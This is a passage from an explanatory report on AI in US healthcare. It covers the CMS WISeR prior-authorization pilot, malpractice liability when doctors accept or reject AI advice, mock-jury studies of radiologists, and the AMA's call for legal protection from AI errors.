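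The pilot has reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes a *JAMA* study that compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, epidural injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly. The effect weakened in the second quarter. The researchers could not tell whether the treatments that patients missed would have been wasteful, so their results do not show whether the reviewers were right.

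WISeR looks like high-impact AI under the 2025 memorandum, which would require testing before use. But EFF's records show that the company reviewing requests in Ohio warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The company said it would approve every request until the software was ready.

The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the notice launching the WISeR pilot substantially affects the rights of patients and providers, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. Lawmakers have so far left the pilot running. The stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could use the next spending bill to end the pilot.

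### Who pays when a patient is harmed

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused an injury. The doctor's insurer or employer usually pays. A hospital may also be liable if it chose or maintained a tool carelessly. In the United States, suing the software company is harder, partly because courts have often not treated software as a product and partly because a doctor made the final decision. A new EU directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

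In public services, by contrast, judges are generally immune from claims for damages, and someone who is wrongly refused benefits or asylum normally appeals against the decision instead of suing the official.

AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an analysis of eight situations in which a doctor follows or rejects an AI's advice. The advice may be for standard or unusual care, and it may be right or wrong for the patient. Four of the eight end in injury:

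| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which is right | Rejects it | Yes |
| Standard care, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Unusual care, which is right | Rejects it | No |
| Unusual care, which is wrong | Follows it | Yes |

A doctor is liable only for departing from standard care, whatever the AI advised. The safest course legally is therefore to follow the tool only when its advice matches standard practice, even though it could help most where standard practice is wrong for the patient. The standard of care may change if most doctors come to rely on AI.

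Few cases have tested this analysis. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), the head of a large American malpractice insurer says he has seen almost no lawsuits involving AI. Most of the evidence comes from mock juries.

### The pressure to agree with the tool

In an experiment described in Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. The decision concerned the dose of a chemotherapy drug, according to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*. Participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the AI advised an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection.

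More recent research found that rejecting correct advice from an AI tool can increase a professional's legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported the study's main figures in November, but they come from an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that *NEJM AI* published in June 2025. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, with serious harm to the patient.

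| What the AI did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Radiologists can reasonably be expected to look again after a warning, but they also have to dismiss many false warnings, and the participants saw only a case in which the warning was correct. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) also reports that participants blamed the radiologist less when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

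A radiologist who rejects a correct alarm may face a lawsuit, but one who agrees with a false alarm has little to fear from a court because the usual result is an unnecessary test. In the Aberdeen breast-screening study, the tool flagged 1,345 women whom radiologists had cleared, and radiologists then recalled only 55 of them. If fear of liability had led them to recall all 1,345, another 1,290 women would have had further tests. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine. Nobody has yet measured how much it changes what radiologists do at work.

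Hospitals could reduce the pressure by changing how radiologists work. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes another mock-jury experiment about a missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The second reading takes time, and in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, judging a case before seeing the AI's prediction did not clearly improve diagnoses. A hospital might therefore lower its legal risk without making patients safer.

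Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls doctors' position "no-win" because employers expect them to rely on opaque tools while they remain fully accountable for the results. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A broad legal shield could make doctors more willing to reject bad advice, but it would weaken their incentive to check for it. Disclosing error rates is less likely to weaken that incentive, and the mock jury results suggest that it would make blame fairer.
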